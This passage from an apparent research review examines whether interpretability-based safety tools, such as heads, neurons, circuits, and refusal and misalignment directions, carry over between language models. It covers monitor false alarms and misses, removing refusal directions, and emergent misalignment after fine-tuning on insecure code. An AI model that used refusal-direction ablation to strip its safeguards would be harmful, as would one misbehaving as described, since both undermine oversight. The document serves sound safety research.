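In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was 40 to 80 percent of the way through. Allowing matches from any layer raised scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers matched neighbouring layers more often. Depth is therefore more consistent across seeds than the exact behaviour of a middle-layer head.

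The study does not establish why heads in the middle layers are the least stable, but redundancy may explain part of the difference in scores. Middle-layer heads are also the most distinct from others in their own layer, so they have fewer chances of a good match than early-layer heads with several near-duplicates. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, also tended to be less stable. Stability fell as prompts grew longer, and Bali's length test used prompts of at most 50 words, so stability may be lower still on long-document tasks such as those in Anand's study.

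An experiment with weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, supports the link to weight size. Bali's team trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and AdamW, a variant that applies this shrinkage separately from the main update. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without multi-layer perceptrons, and it had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. A developer could therefore make components easier to find again after retraining without an obvious loss of performance. Many large language models may already have this benefit, because AdamW is a common choice for training them.

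Bali and colleagues also removed heads one by one and measured how much perplexity rose (higher perplexity means worse text prediction). In deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to raise perplexity more than removing a stable one from the same layer. Redundancy could explain this too. A head with near-duplicates is easy to match in another copy of the model, and removing it does little harm because the others can take over. If the pattern holds in larger models, the heads most worth monitoring would be among the hardest to match across copies. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and a layer in these models has only 8 to 16 heads.

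The residual stream looked more stable across copies than the heads that add to it. Different sets of heads can add up to a similar total, which would help explain why copies with different heads behave alike. How much more stable it is remains hard to judge, because Bali's team used CKA for the residual stream and cosine similarity for the heads. A CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7, and Usama and Chang found that CKA can be high even in untrained models.

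Xu's work on circuits shows that a new seed can change which heads a model relies on. Six copies of a 51-million-weight model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one copy, a search for the heads most responsible identified four in the first layer, and removing them lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 percent. In the other five, the same search identified heads in the last three of the eight layers. Removing the first copy's heads at the positions identified in a second copy left its accuracy almost unchanged at 84 percent.

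The reverse test was less clear. Removing the heads at the first copy's four positions from the second copy lowered its accuracy from 53 to 25 percent, as much as removing the second copy's own heads. Xu takes this to mean that both copies use the same four first-layer heads. Since head numbers are arbitrary across seeds, a simpler explanation is that the second copy needs its first layer in general. Xu's comparison can't rule this out, because the random heads removed from that copy came only from later layers.

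### Universal heads and exact positions

One result seems to contradict the idea that the positions of heads are arbitrary. Bair and colleagues removed random subsets of heads from three Llama and three Qwen models, measured the effect on several abilities, and used regression to estimate how much each head mattered. Most of the important heads affected one ability, such as mathematics. A few, which the team calls universal heads, affected many. Universal heads appeared in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. The paper reports that they were typically among the last heads in the layer.

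A "universal" head here is one that a single model needs for many tasks. Removing one such head, number 29 in the second layer, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, coding scores by 63 and general benchmark scores by 38. Without it, the model often repeated itself or produced degenerate text. Another universal head attended almost entirely to the first token of the prompt. These heads seem to support the model's basic operation, so a safety tool that altered them would risk breaking it.

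The universal heads match in position mostly within the Llama family. In both the 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter Llama models, heads 29 and 31 of the second layer are universal, with heads numbered from 0 to 31. The 3-billion-parameter model has 24 heads per layer, and its universal heads are the last one or two. In the Qwen models, the universal heads are the fourth of 28 and the twenty-eighth of 40, so they share only the first layer with their Llama counterparts.

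The Llama models probably agree because they have a common origin. Meta made the two smaller models by pruning the 8-billion-weight one and training the result further, instead of starting from new random weights, so their heads were likely to stay in place. Xu found similar persistence in a GPT-2-style model whose training data changed to a different collection of web text partway through. The same five induction heads remained above the selectivity threshold throughout.

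Separately trained models provide a better test, and one recent comparison found no match. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small has many heads in its first three layers that matter across tasks, which ablation confirmed. In Pythia-160M, ablating a comparable set of nine heads had no more effect than ablating nine random heads. The paper attributes this partly to noise in its method and partly to Pythia doing similar work in later layers. Pythia may therefore still have such heads, but researchers can't count on finding them at the same depth.

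### What survives a change of seed, size or family

A head's number identifies the corresponding head in another model only when one model inherits its weights from the other, as fine-tuned, pruned and further-trained versions do. A tool tied to specific positions could reasonably be tried on these versions first. Head numbers don't carry over to a model trained from scratch, even with the same architecture and data. When the seed changes, a head's depth is a better guide than its number, but Xu's six copies show that depth can fail for a particular task.

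Simple functional roles recur most consistently across models. Induction heads and the previous-token heads they depend on appear across seeds, sizes and families, although the number of heads that perform each role varies. A role's importance for a given task is much less consistent. In Xu's comparison, it changed even within a family, between OLMo and OLMoE, which have similar data and architecture.

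A safety tool that finds heads by their role must therefore also ablate them in each new model to confirm that the behaviour depends on them. Developers would have to repeat the search and the ablation each time they train a model from scratch. The evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from text copying and short puzzles in models with about a billion weights or fewer. Heads that detect harmful requests may recur less reliably than induction heads, because induction has a precise definition and is useful for almost any text, while refusal depends heavily on how each developer trains its models.

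## How reliable is the role assigned to a component within one model?

Ablation can confirm that a behaviour depends on a head without showing what the head contributes. A model might lose its ability to subtract because the ablated head signalled "subtract", because it kept track of the numbers, or because it helped the model write any answer. Researchers who misidentify the head's role in one model will search for the wrong thing in the next.

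### Moving a head's activation into another prompt

Quirke tested how far the usual evidence supports claims about a head's role. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It compared factual questions with five other kinds of short question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. Quirke zeroed each head and looked for those whose removal lowered the log-probability of the correct answer much more on one kind of question than on the others. This search found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type.

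Simple probes identified which kind of question the model was answering from the selected heads' activations, with 76 to 93 percent accuracy. After an ablation, restoring a head's activations from an undamaged run on the same prompt often repaired most of the damage. The hardest test moved a head's activation into a prompt that asked for a different operation. If a head holds the instruction "find the largest", its activation should push a model asked for the smallest of 3, 8, 12 and 20 away from 3 and towards 20.

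Such a shift could have other causes, so Quirke added matched controls. The same-answer control uses two prompts that need different operations but have the same answer, such as 4 + 5 and 3 × 3. A head that carried "add" would push the answer to the second prompt towards 6 (3 + 3). If its activation instead raises the score of 9 as much as ordinary patches raise the source prompt's answer, the head is carrying something about the answer or the prompt in general. The same-computation control moves an activation between prompts that ask for the same operation in different contexts. This introduces no new operation, so any effect must come from the rest of the source prompt.

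The clock-time questions in Qwen show why the controls matter. Removing the five selected heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely, compared with at most 1.6 times for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then took this head's activation from a prompt that required adding hours and inserted it into one that required subtracting them. The head brought over general context from the source prompt. The source prompt's answer became about 3.4 times as likely, which could be mistaken for a transfer of addition, but the same-computation control made the source's answer about 3.8 times as likely, and impossible answers also became more likely.

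Roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation received the full set of controls, and none of the tested heads transferred an operation cleanly. Quirke gives details for eight heads or sets of heads that had passed the three easier tests. The controls matched the effects of three of them, and the other five had almost no effect or pushed the answer the wrong way.

One Qwen head looked specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probabilities. But in a count of correct written answers, ablating the head lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 on other questions, mostly about clock times. The head seems to support whatever answer the model is about to give, so "arithmetic head" would have been a misleading label.

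The heads may still carry operations despite these failures. To check the method, Quirke added a direction known to carry a task to prompts that left the task unstated, and Qwen's success rate rose from 27 to 80 percent. The same direction had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite, and the tests on heads used this harder kind of prompt. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, the method did override an explicit instruction, but only in one of three training runs. A large model may also hold an operation in several places, in which case the unchanged heads would outweigh the one that was changed.

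Quirke also acknowledges that each kind of question had only 25 items in fixed templates, that most of the transfer results have no confidence intervals, and that the main tests did not cover multi-layer perceptrons or larger models. The study is good evidence that a head can pass the three easier tests and still fail the fourth, but much weaker evidence about where the operation is located in these models.

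### Different circuits for the same task

A component's role may also hold for only some examples of a task. Researchers often describe a task's mechanism as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the network. To find one, they usually average each connection's importance over many examples and keep the highest-ranked ones. This produces a single circuit even if the model handles some of the examples differently.

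Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, examined what this averaging hides. They scored circuits by faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the correct answer and a wrong one, and G is the whole model. C is the model with all activations outside the circuit replaced by those from a different prompt, and ∅ is the baseline, in which the circuit's activations are replaced too. If the gap is 10 for the whole model, 8 for the circuit and 2 for the baseline, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75.

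The first experiment deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and remembering which box holds which object. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and almost all of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore pass the standard test while combining two mechanisms.

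They then made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Remembering which box holds what | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
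| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs worked in both directions, but 172 of the 272 one-way tests succeeded, so most circuits had some use outside their own variant. The box task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Sequence completion, the usual test for induction heads, transferred every time, which fits the evidence that induction is unusually consistent across models.

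Some of the failures were large. A Qwen circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object. Similarly, a circuit that a developer found by studying refusals of short requests could be unfaithful when harmful instructions appear deep inside a document. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses that need their own tests.

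### Consistency and specificity

A circuit targeted by a safety tool should recur across examples of a task and matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They measured both on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights.

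The researchers built circuits from attention heads and whole multi-layer perceptrons, then from individual neurons, using two methods to estimate each unit's importance. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10 percent of units by estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. Consistency is the share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own circuit instead of another task's.

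| Units | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and multi-layer perceptrons | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and multi-layer perceptrons | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of larger components recurred reliably, but disabling them harmed other tasks about as much as their own. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, but contained only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for a typical example. A monitor built on those neurons could raise few false alarms and still miss cases that depend on other neurons.

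The low specificity in the first two rows reflects the multi-layer perceptrons more than the heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole multi-layer perceptrons, each containing thousands of neurons. A unit that large is unlikely to serve only one task. The other three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text, much like one of the universal heads that Bair's team found, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task was. Addition was an exception, because removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

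The choice of method also affects which components a researcher finds, as it did for retrieval heads. For the same task, the two methods found component circuits with an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit). One method, EAP-IG, found circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

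### The case for single-purpose neurons

Many researchers moved from neurons to learned features because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Recent work on larger models suggests that neurons are more specialised than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

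Cammarata argues that many neurons that appear to have several unrelated functions have extended one original function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final set of examples might think the neuron combined unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one Llama neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases.

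Whether this neuron has one function depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use, including coherent inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and argues that a unit can meet some but not others. The "John" neuron has a single causal role, but its inputs are not coherent. A tool that edits the model's output could therefore use it to promote "John", but a detector that used it to find religious text would raise false alarms on discussions of password cracking.

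In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating a neuron from its description recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing it. The first test is easier, because random text rarely resembles the passages that make a neuron fire. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a harder comparison for models that read code, which would test a neuron on code where a construct plays its proper role, code where the same token appears in another role, and ordinary code. A neuron that supposedly detects "return" statements should not fire on the word "return" in a comment.

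Neurons could each have a single purpose and still show the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. If one neuron responds to volcanoes and another to magnets, science questions on those two topics will use different neurons, even though each neuron has a clear role. A broad behaviour such as deception could likewise involve different interpretable neurons in each case.

The number of neurons needed for each token also limits what a reader can learn from any one of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study did not test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate.

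Even so, neurons are useful for some safety work within one model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which require extra training. Shone and Dunlap report in the second part of their work that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods. They could also help auditors find hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original.

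### Legibility and correspondence

A neuron can be legible, meaning that a person can accurately describe what it does, even if no neuron in another model does the same thing. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. Even if every neuron in both had a clear description, the general car neuron would have no single match in the larger model.

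Two neurons can also be counterparts, responding alike across thousands of texts, even if nobody can say what those texts have in common. The low rate of matching among GPT-2 neurons therefore does not contradict Cammarata's estimate.

Legibility makes it easier to search a new model for the counterpart of a known safety neuron. A developer could describe each neuron in the new model, look for descriptions that match the known neuron's, and test the matches. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, however, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the findings about legible neurons apply to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures.

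### What a safety tool must show on its own model

A developer who believes that a few attention heads detect requests for help with weapons should choose the heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) is a useful example of such testing. It studies heads through which cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, change a model's choice. For Gemma-2-2b, the researchers selected the heads using 20 cases in which a cue had changed the answer and validated them on 20 others. They also compared the selected heads with random sets of the same size and checked whether their interventions left correct answers intact on prompts without a cue.

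The developer's test prompts should include harmless texts that resemble dangerous ones, such as news reports about bombings. They should also vary the wording, language, length and position of the request. The developer should report results separately for each variation, because an average could hide a complete failure on one kind of prompt, just as a single circuit can hide two mechanisms.

A version of the same-answer control would test what the heads carry. A model may reply "I can't help with that" because a request is dangerous or because the user forgot to attach a file. If activations from the missing-file case increase refusals of an unrelated request as much as activations from the dangerous case do, the heads probably carry the decision to decline, or its wording, rather than the recognition of danger.

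The evidence required also depends on how the developer uses the heads. A monitor that only reads them must separate dangerous from harmless prompts with an acceptable rate of false alarms, and well enough to justify using it instead of an ordinary classifier. If a tool switches heads off, the developer must show that this changes the target behaviour more than switching off random heads does, with little harm to other abilities. The requirement is hardest to meet for a tool that inserts a recorded activation to trigger a refusal, because the activation must work on prompts other than the one it came from, including prompts that explicitly tell the model to comply.

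## Can a direction found in one model be carried to another through a learned map?

A developer could try to transfer a finished tool to each new model instead of searching again for the right heads or neurons. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so the developer must first learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. This requires running both models on the same prompts, but the prompts don't need labels.

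### Why a simple map might work

Earlier work on model stitching gave reason to expect that a learned map would work. Stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a single trained linear layer. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) describes 2021 experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which stitched networks performed only modestly worse than the originals. Huh and colleagues went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that models trained on different data and for different objectives converge towards a shared representation. If so, much of the difference between two models would be a difference in coordinates, which a map could remove.

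To fit a map, researchers record each model's activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of each prompt. If x is the source model's activation and y the target's, a linear map predicts y as xW + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a constant vector. Ridge regression finds the W that minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty matters because W has millions of entries and researchers usually have only a few thousand prompts. Multiplying a source direction by W gives a direction in the target model. The constant b drops out because a direction is a difference between activations.

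R² compares a map's squared error on new prompts with the squared error from always guessing the average target activation. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, ridge maps averaged 0.34 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Maps restricted to a pure rotation averaged −0.56, so separately trained models evidently differ by more than a rotation.

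### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of carrying tools from one model to another. The test used 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Each model served as the source for each of the others, which gave 110 ordered pairs.

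The team carried three tools:

- A refusal direction, the average activation on 128 harmful instructions minus the average on 128 harmless ones. The researchers added it to the target's activations and counted how many of 64 other harmless prompts the target refused.
- A correctness direction, built from 50 multiple-choice questions by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right one. It picks the candidate answer whose activation extends furthest along it. The test questions came from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.
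- A sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews and tested on 500 others.

They measured recovery as

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

where E_carried is the result with the carried tool, E_native is the result with the target's own tool, and E₀ is the result without either. Gemma-2-9B, for instance, answered 64 percent of the ARC questions correctly by its ordinary scoring and 85 percent with its own correctness direction. A carried direction with 88 percent recovery would raise it to about 82 percent. Recovery is negative if the carried direction chooses answers less accurately than the ordinary scoring does.

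The three controls, all the same length as the real tool, were a random direction, a random direction at right angles to the target model's own direction, and a random source direction carried through the same kind of map. The last control matters most, because a map might turn any input into a vector that changes the target's behaviour.

Recovery is meaningless when the target's own tool has no effect, so some models served only as sources on some tests. Mistral-7B refused 9 percent of harmful prompts to begin with, so it was only a source on the refusal test, which left 10 targets and 100 pairs.

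### The map's training data

Armstrong and colleagues fitted several maps for each pair, changing only the prompts. Their general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, including law, programming and arithmetic. Another version added unlabeled prompts like those the tool operates on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for the refusal direction, questions paired with candidate answers for the correctness direction, and reviews for the sentiment probe. A deliberately narrow map used only 600 grade-school math problems.

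| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus the tool's kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The tool's kind of prompt only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
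| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent. The figure for random directions on ARC is large and negative because they amount to guessing among the candidate answers, which is much less accurate than a model's ordinary scoring.

In one example from the paper, a user asks Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to computer programming. The model still lists the jobs when researchers apply a refusal direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B through the general map. After they add harmful and harmless instructions to the map's training data, the carried direction makes the model decline, just as Llama's own refusal direction does.

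Refusal needed very few extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, recovery averaged 102 percent over 500 runs. It was at least 80 percent in 97 percent of the runs and 44 percent in the weakest. Correctness improved more gradually and needed up to 200 questions from each dataset.

The general map's ARC figure is low even though its training data included 600 ARC questions. Those prompts contained only the question, whereas the correctness direction operates on a question followed by a candidate answer. Training prompts on the right subject therefore don't help much if they put the model in a different state from the one the tool will work in.

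When the map was trained on the right data, refusal directions transferred about as well across model families as within them, with recovery averaging 102 percent in both cases. A direction from the 1-billion-weight Llama steered the 70-billion-weight one with 101 percent recovery. On ARC, recovery still depended on the source model. Every source with at least 2.6 billion weights averaged 86 percent or more, while the two smallest ranged from −25 to 89 percent across targets. These two models' own correctness directions barely worked on ARC, so there was little effect to transfer.

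The gap between 54 and 102 percent depends partly on how strongly the directions were applied. Both figures come from a single strength per target, the lowest at which the target's own direction made it refuse half of the harmless prompts. Over the whole range of strengths, the general map recovered 67 percent and the map with added prompts 95 percent. The researchers also removed the direction while the target processed harmful prompts and measured how far refusals fell. In this test, the added prompts raised recovery only from 71 to 82 percent, with widely overlapping intervals, so their benefit for removal is uncertain.

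### Coverage, with a small example

Armstrong and colleagues explain the results by how well the map's training data cover the tool. Let X contain the source's activations on the training prompts, one row per prompt, after subtracting the average. Y contains the target's activations on the same prompts, treated in the same way. Ridge regression gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. If δ is the tool in the source, the carried tool is δW. The coverage score is

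c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The matrix S shrinks each part of the tool according to how much the training data vary along it. If the squared variation along one of the data's main axes adds up to s, S multiplies that part of the tool by s/(s + λ). Plenty of variation leaves the part almost intact, and none reduces it to zero. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1, and computing it requires no labels from the target.

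Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The horizontal coordinate varies with a prompt's subject and the vertical coordinate with how dangerous the request is. The training prompts are all harmless questions on different subjects, with a squared variation of 99 along the horizontal axis and 0 along the vertical. Let λ be 1, and suppose the target has the same coordinates as the source.

- A purely horizontal tool, (1, 0), becomes (0.99, 0). Its coverage is 0.99 and it arrives pointing the right way.
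- A purely vertical tool, (0, 1), becomes (0, 0). Its coverage is 0 and nothing arrives.
- A tool that uses both axes, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (0.594, 0). Its coverage is 0.59, and it arrives 53 degrees away from the target's own tool.

If we add dangerous and harmless requests until the variation along the vertical axis rises to 9, the vertical part of the mixed tool shrinks only to 0.72. The carried tool is then (0.594, 0.72), its coverage is 0.93, and the error falls to about 3 degrees.

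Proposition 1 of the paper makes this general. It assumes a linear correspondence between the two models: on both the training prompts and the tool's own prompts, y = xA + b + ε, where A is a fixed matrix and ε is noise that averages zero whatever x is. The target's own tool is then δA on average. Because Y is XA plus noise, the ridge formula gives a carried tool of δSA on average. The only systematic difference between them comes from the part of δ that S removed:

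E[carried] − E[native] = −λδ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹A

The angle θ between the two average tools satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector of length 1. The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when the correspondence stretches other directions much more than the tool. In the example κ is 1. The mixed tool's coverage before the extra prompts then allows an error of up to 54 degrees, very close to the actual 53.

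For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with the general map and 0.995 with the added prompts. If κ were 1, these scores would limit the error to about 28 and 6 degrees. If κ were 2, the limits would be about 72 and 12 degrees. The bound with the added prompts would still be useful, but the general map's error could be small or large.

### How well coverage predicts recovery

For refusal, the relationship between coverage and recovery was strong and resembled a threshold. Recovery averaged 99 percent in runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4 percent in runs with coverage below 0.8. Across more than 16,000 runs with all the tools, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment.

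This threshold does not carry over to other tools. TruthfulQA recovery averaged 77 percent at a coverage of 0.64 and ARC recovery averaged 88 percent at 0.83, but refusal recovery was only 54 percent at 0.88. A developer with a new kind of tool would need to test it on models where the answer is known to learn what coverage score is good enough.

Coverage is also little help in choosing a source model. Its correlation with recovery was −0.05 among refusal pairs that all used the general map. Armstrong and colleagues found a measure that works better. They inserted each source's mapped activations into the target model and measured how much the target's next-word predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised average refusal recovery from 54 to 67 percent, while choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80 percent.

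The map's R² on the tool's own prompts is a simpler explanation than coverage, and it predicted recovery about equally well, with a correlation of 0.74 for refusal. The experiment therefore shows that a map must be accurate where the tool works, but not that the coverage formula is the best way to check this.

Comparing a linear map with a more flexible one gives better evidence for a linear correspondence than the usual similarity scores do. Average CKA between models was 0.84 at middle depth, but Usama and Chang found comparable values in untrained networks, so that figure is weak evidence. The team also fitted a kernel map, which can follow a curved relationship. On the ordinary questions, it recovered 54 percent of refusal steering, the same as the linear map, so the added flexibility did not make up for the missing prompts.

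### Failure across subject areas

*Thinking in Different Spaces* found that maps fitted on one kind of question failed badly on another. It paired each of five larger "teacher" models with each of four smaller "students", for 20 pairs. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on TruthfulQA but −3.83 on grade-school mathematics. For maps fitted on mathematics, the average fell from 0.26 on mathematics to −1.73 on TruthfulQA, and every pair failed in both directions. The paper concludes that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate, orthogonal regions of a model's activation space.

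The later study tested whether maps fail on new domains because their training data didn't cover those domains. Across 11 models and nine domains, maps fitted on one domain averaged an R² of 0.48 on that domain and −1.94 on the others, while a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. One linear map can therefore handle both verbal and mathematical questions, which would be surprising if the two needed incompatible translations. The single-domain maps failed on other domains because they had to extrapolate.

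The remedy works only for domains included when fitting the map. A map fitted on eight of the nine domains had an average R² of −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting on a wide variety of prompts did not make it generalize to a new kind.

A negative R² also exaggerates the problem for a carried direction. If the map's predictions are all off by the same amount, R² falls, but the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one average activation from another. *Thinking in Different Spaces* provides evidence that a map's fit may not predict its usefulness. The researchers blended the teacher's mapped activations into the student on questions that only the teacher had answered correctly. This corrected 25 percent of the student's answers on average, and the correction rate for a teacher-student pair had almost no correlation with its R² (−0.07). The correction rates are optimistic, because each is the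 best result from 128 combinations of layers and strengths.

### Directions for emergent misalignment

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) studied emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion weights on insecure code, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral series. The misalignment direction was each model's average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before. Syed subtracted this direction from the model's activations while it answered 115 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming, and counted the responses that still contained code or insecure programming patterns.

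Each model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 responses. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length did almost nothing. Syed then carried the directions between models with ridge regression. Six of the twelve carried directions reduced the count, by 13 to 46 responses. But in all six cases, one or more control directions had at least half as much effect. Syed concludes that the carried directions disrupted the target model generally instead of correcting its misalignment.

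The length of the carried vectors may explain part of this. In Llama, random vectors as long as the model's own direction changed at most 2 responses, while random vectors as long as the direction carried from Qwen produced at least half of a 46-response reduction. The carried vector was probably much longer, and adding a long enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every direction to the same length before adding it.

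Coverage might explain why the carried directions had no specific effect, but the paper reports no coverage scores and doesn't settle the question. Syed fitted the maps on "aligned activations". If these came from the models before fine-tuning, the training data contained no example of the change that the direction represents, and the transfer should fail if coverage matters. If "aligned" means only that the activations were paired prompt by prompt, the data may have included activations from the fine-tuned models, which would weaken the explanation. Refitting the maps on activations from each model before and after fine-tuning, then applying all the vectors at equal length, would be a decisive test.

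Such a test would be easy in the laboratory but awkward in practice. Sending a model harmful requests is enough to put it into the region where refusal operates. But the misalignment direction separates two versions of a model, so covering it would require a misaligned version of the target. A deception monitor could face a similar difficulty. If the source deceives on a prompt and the target answers honestly, the pair of activations does not show how the target represents its own deception. Both models could read the same transcript of a deceptive conversation, but reading about deception may produce different activations from deceiving. No experiment here tests whether such transcripts are a good enough substitute.

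Detection transferred better than correction in Syed's study. For eleven of the twelve pairs, the carried directions distinguished the activations of fine-tuned models from those of the original models with 72 to 93 percent accuracy. The exception was Qwen to Gemma, where accuracy was 23 percent, worse than guessing. The estimates for all three directions carried into Gemma were very unstable, and one 95 percent interval ran from 8 to 97 percent.

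### Reading a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), a separate team, also found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that detection transfers more reliably than steering. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, starting from the observation that the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best for changing it. A good probe gives less weight to dimensions where activations vary for unrelated reasons, while steering usually works best close to the difference between the two classes' average activations. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as that difference did when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

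Steering vectors and probes also need different translations. A steering vector is a movement through the source model's activation space, so Sadeghi and Becker multiplied it by the map from source to target. A probe assigns a score to an activation, so they mapped the target's activations back into the source's space and scored them with the source's probe. This amounts to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the reverse map.

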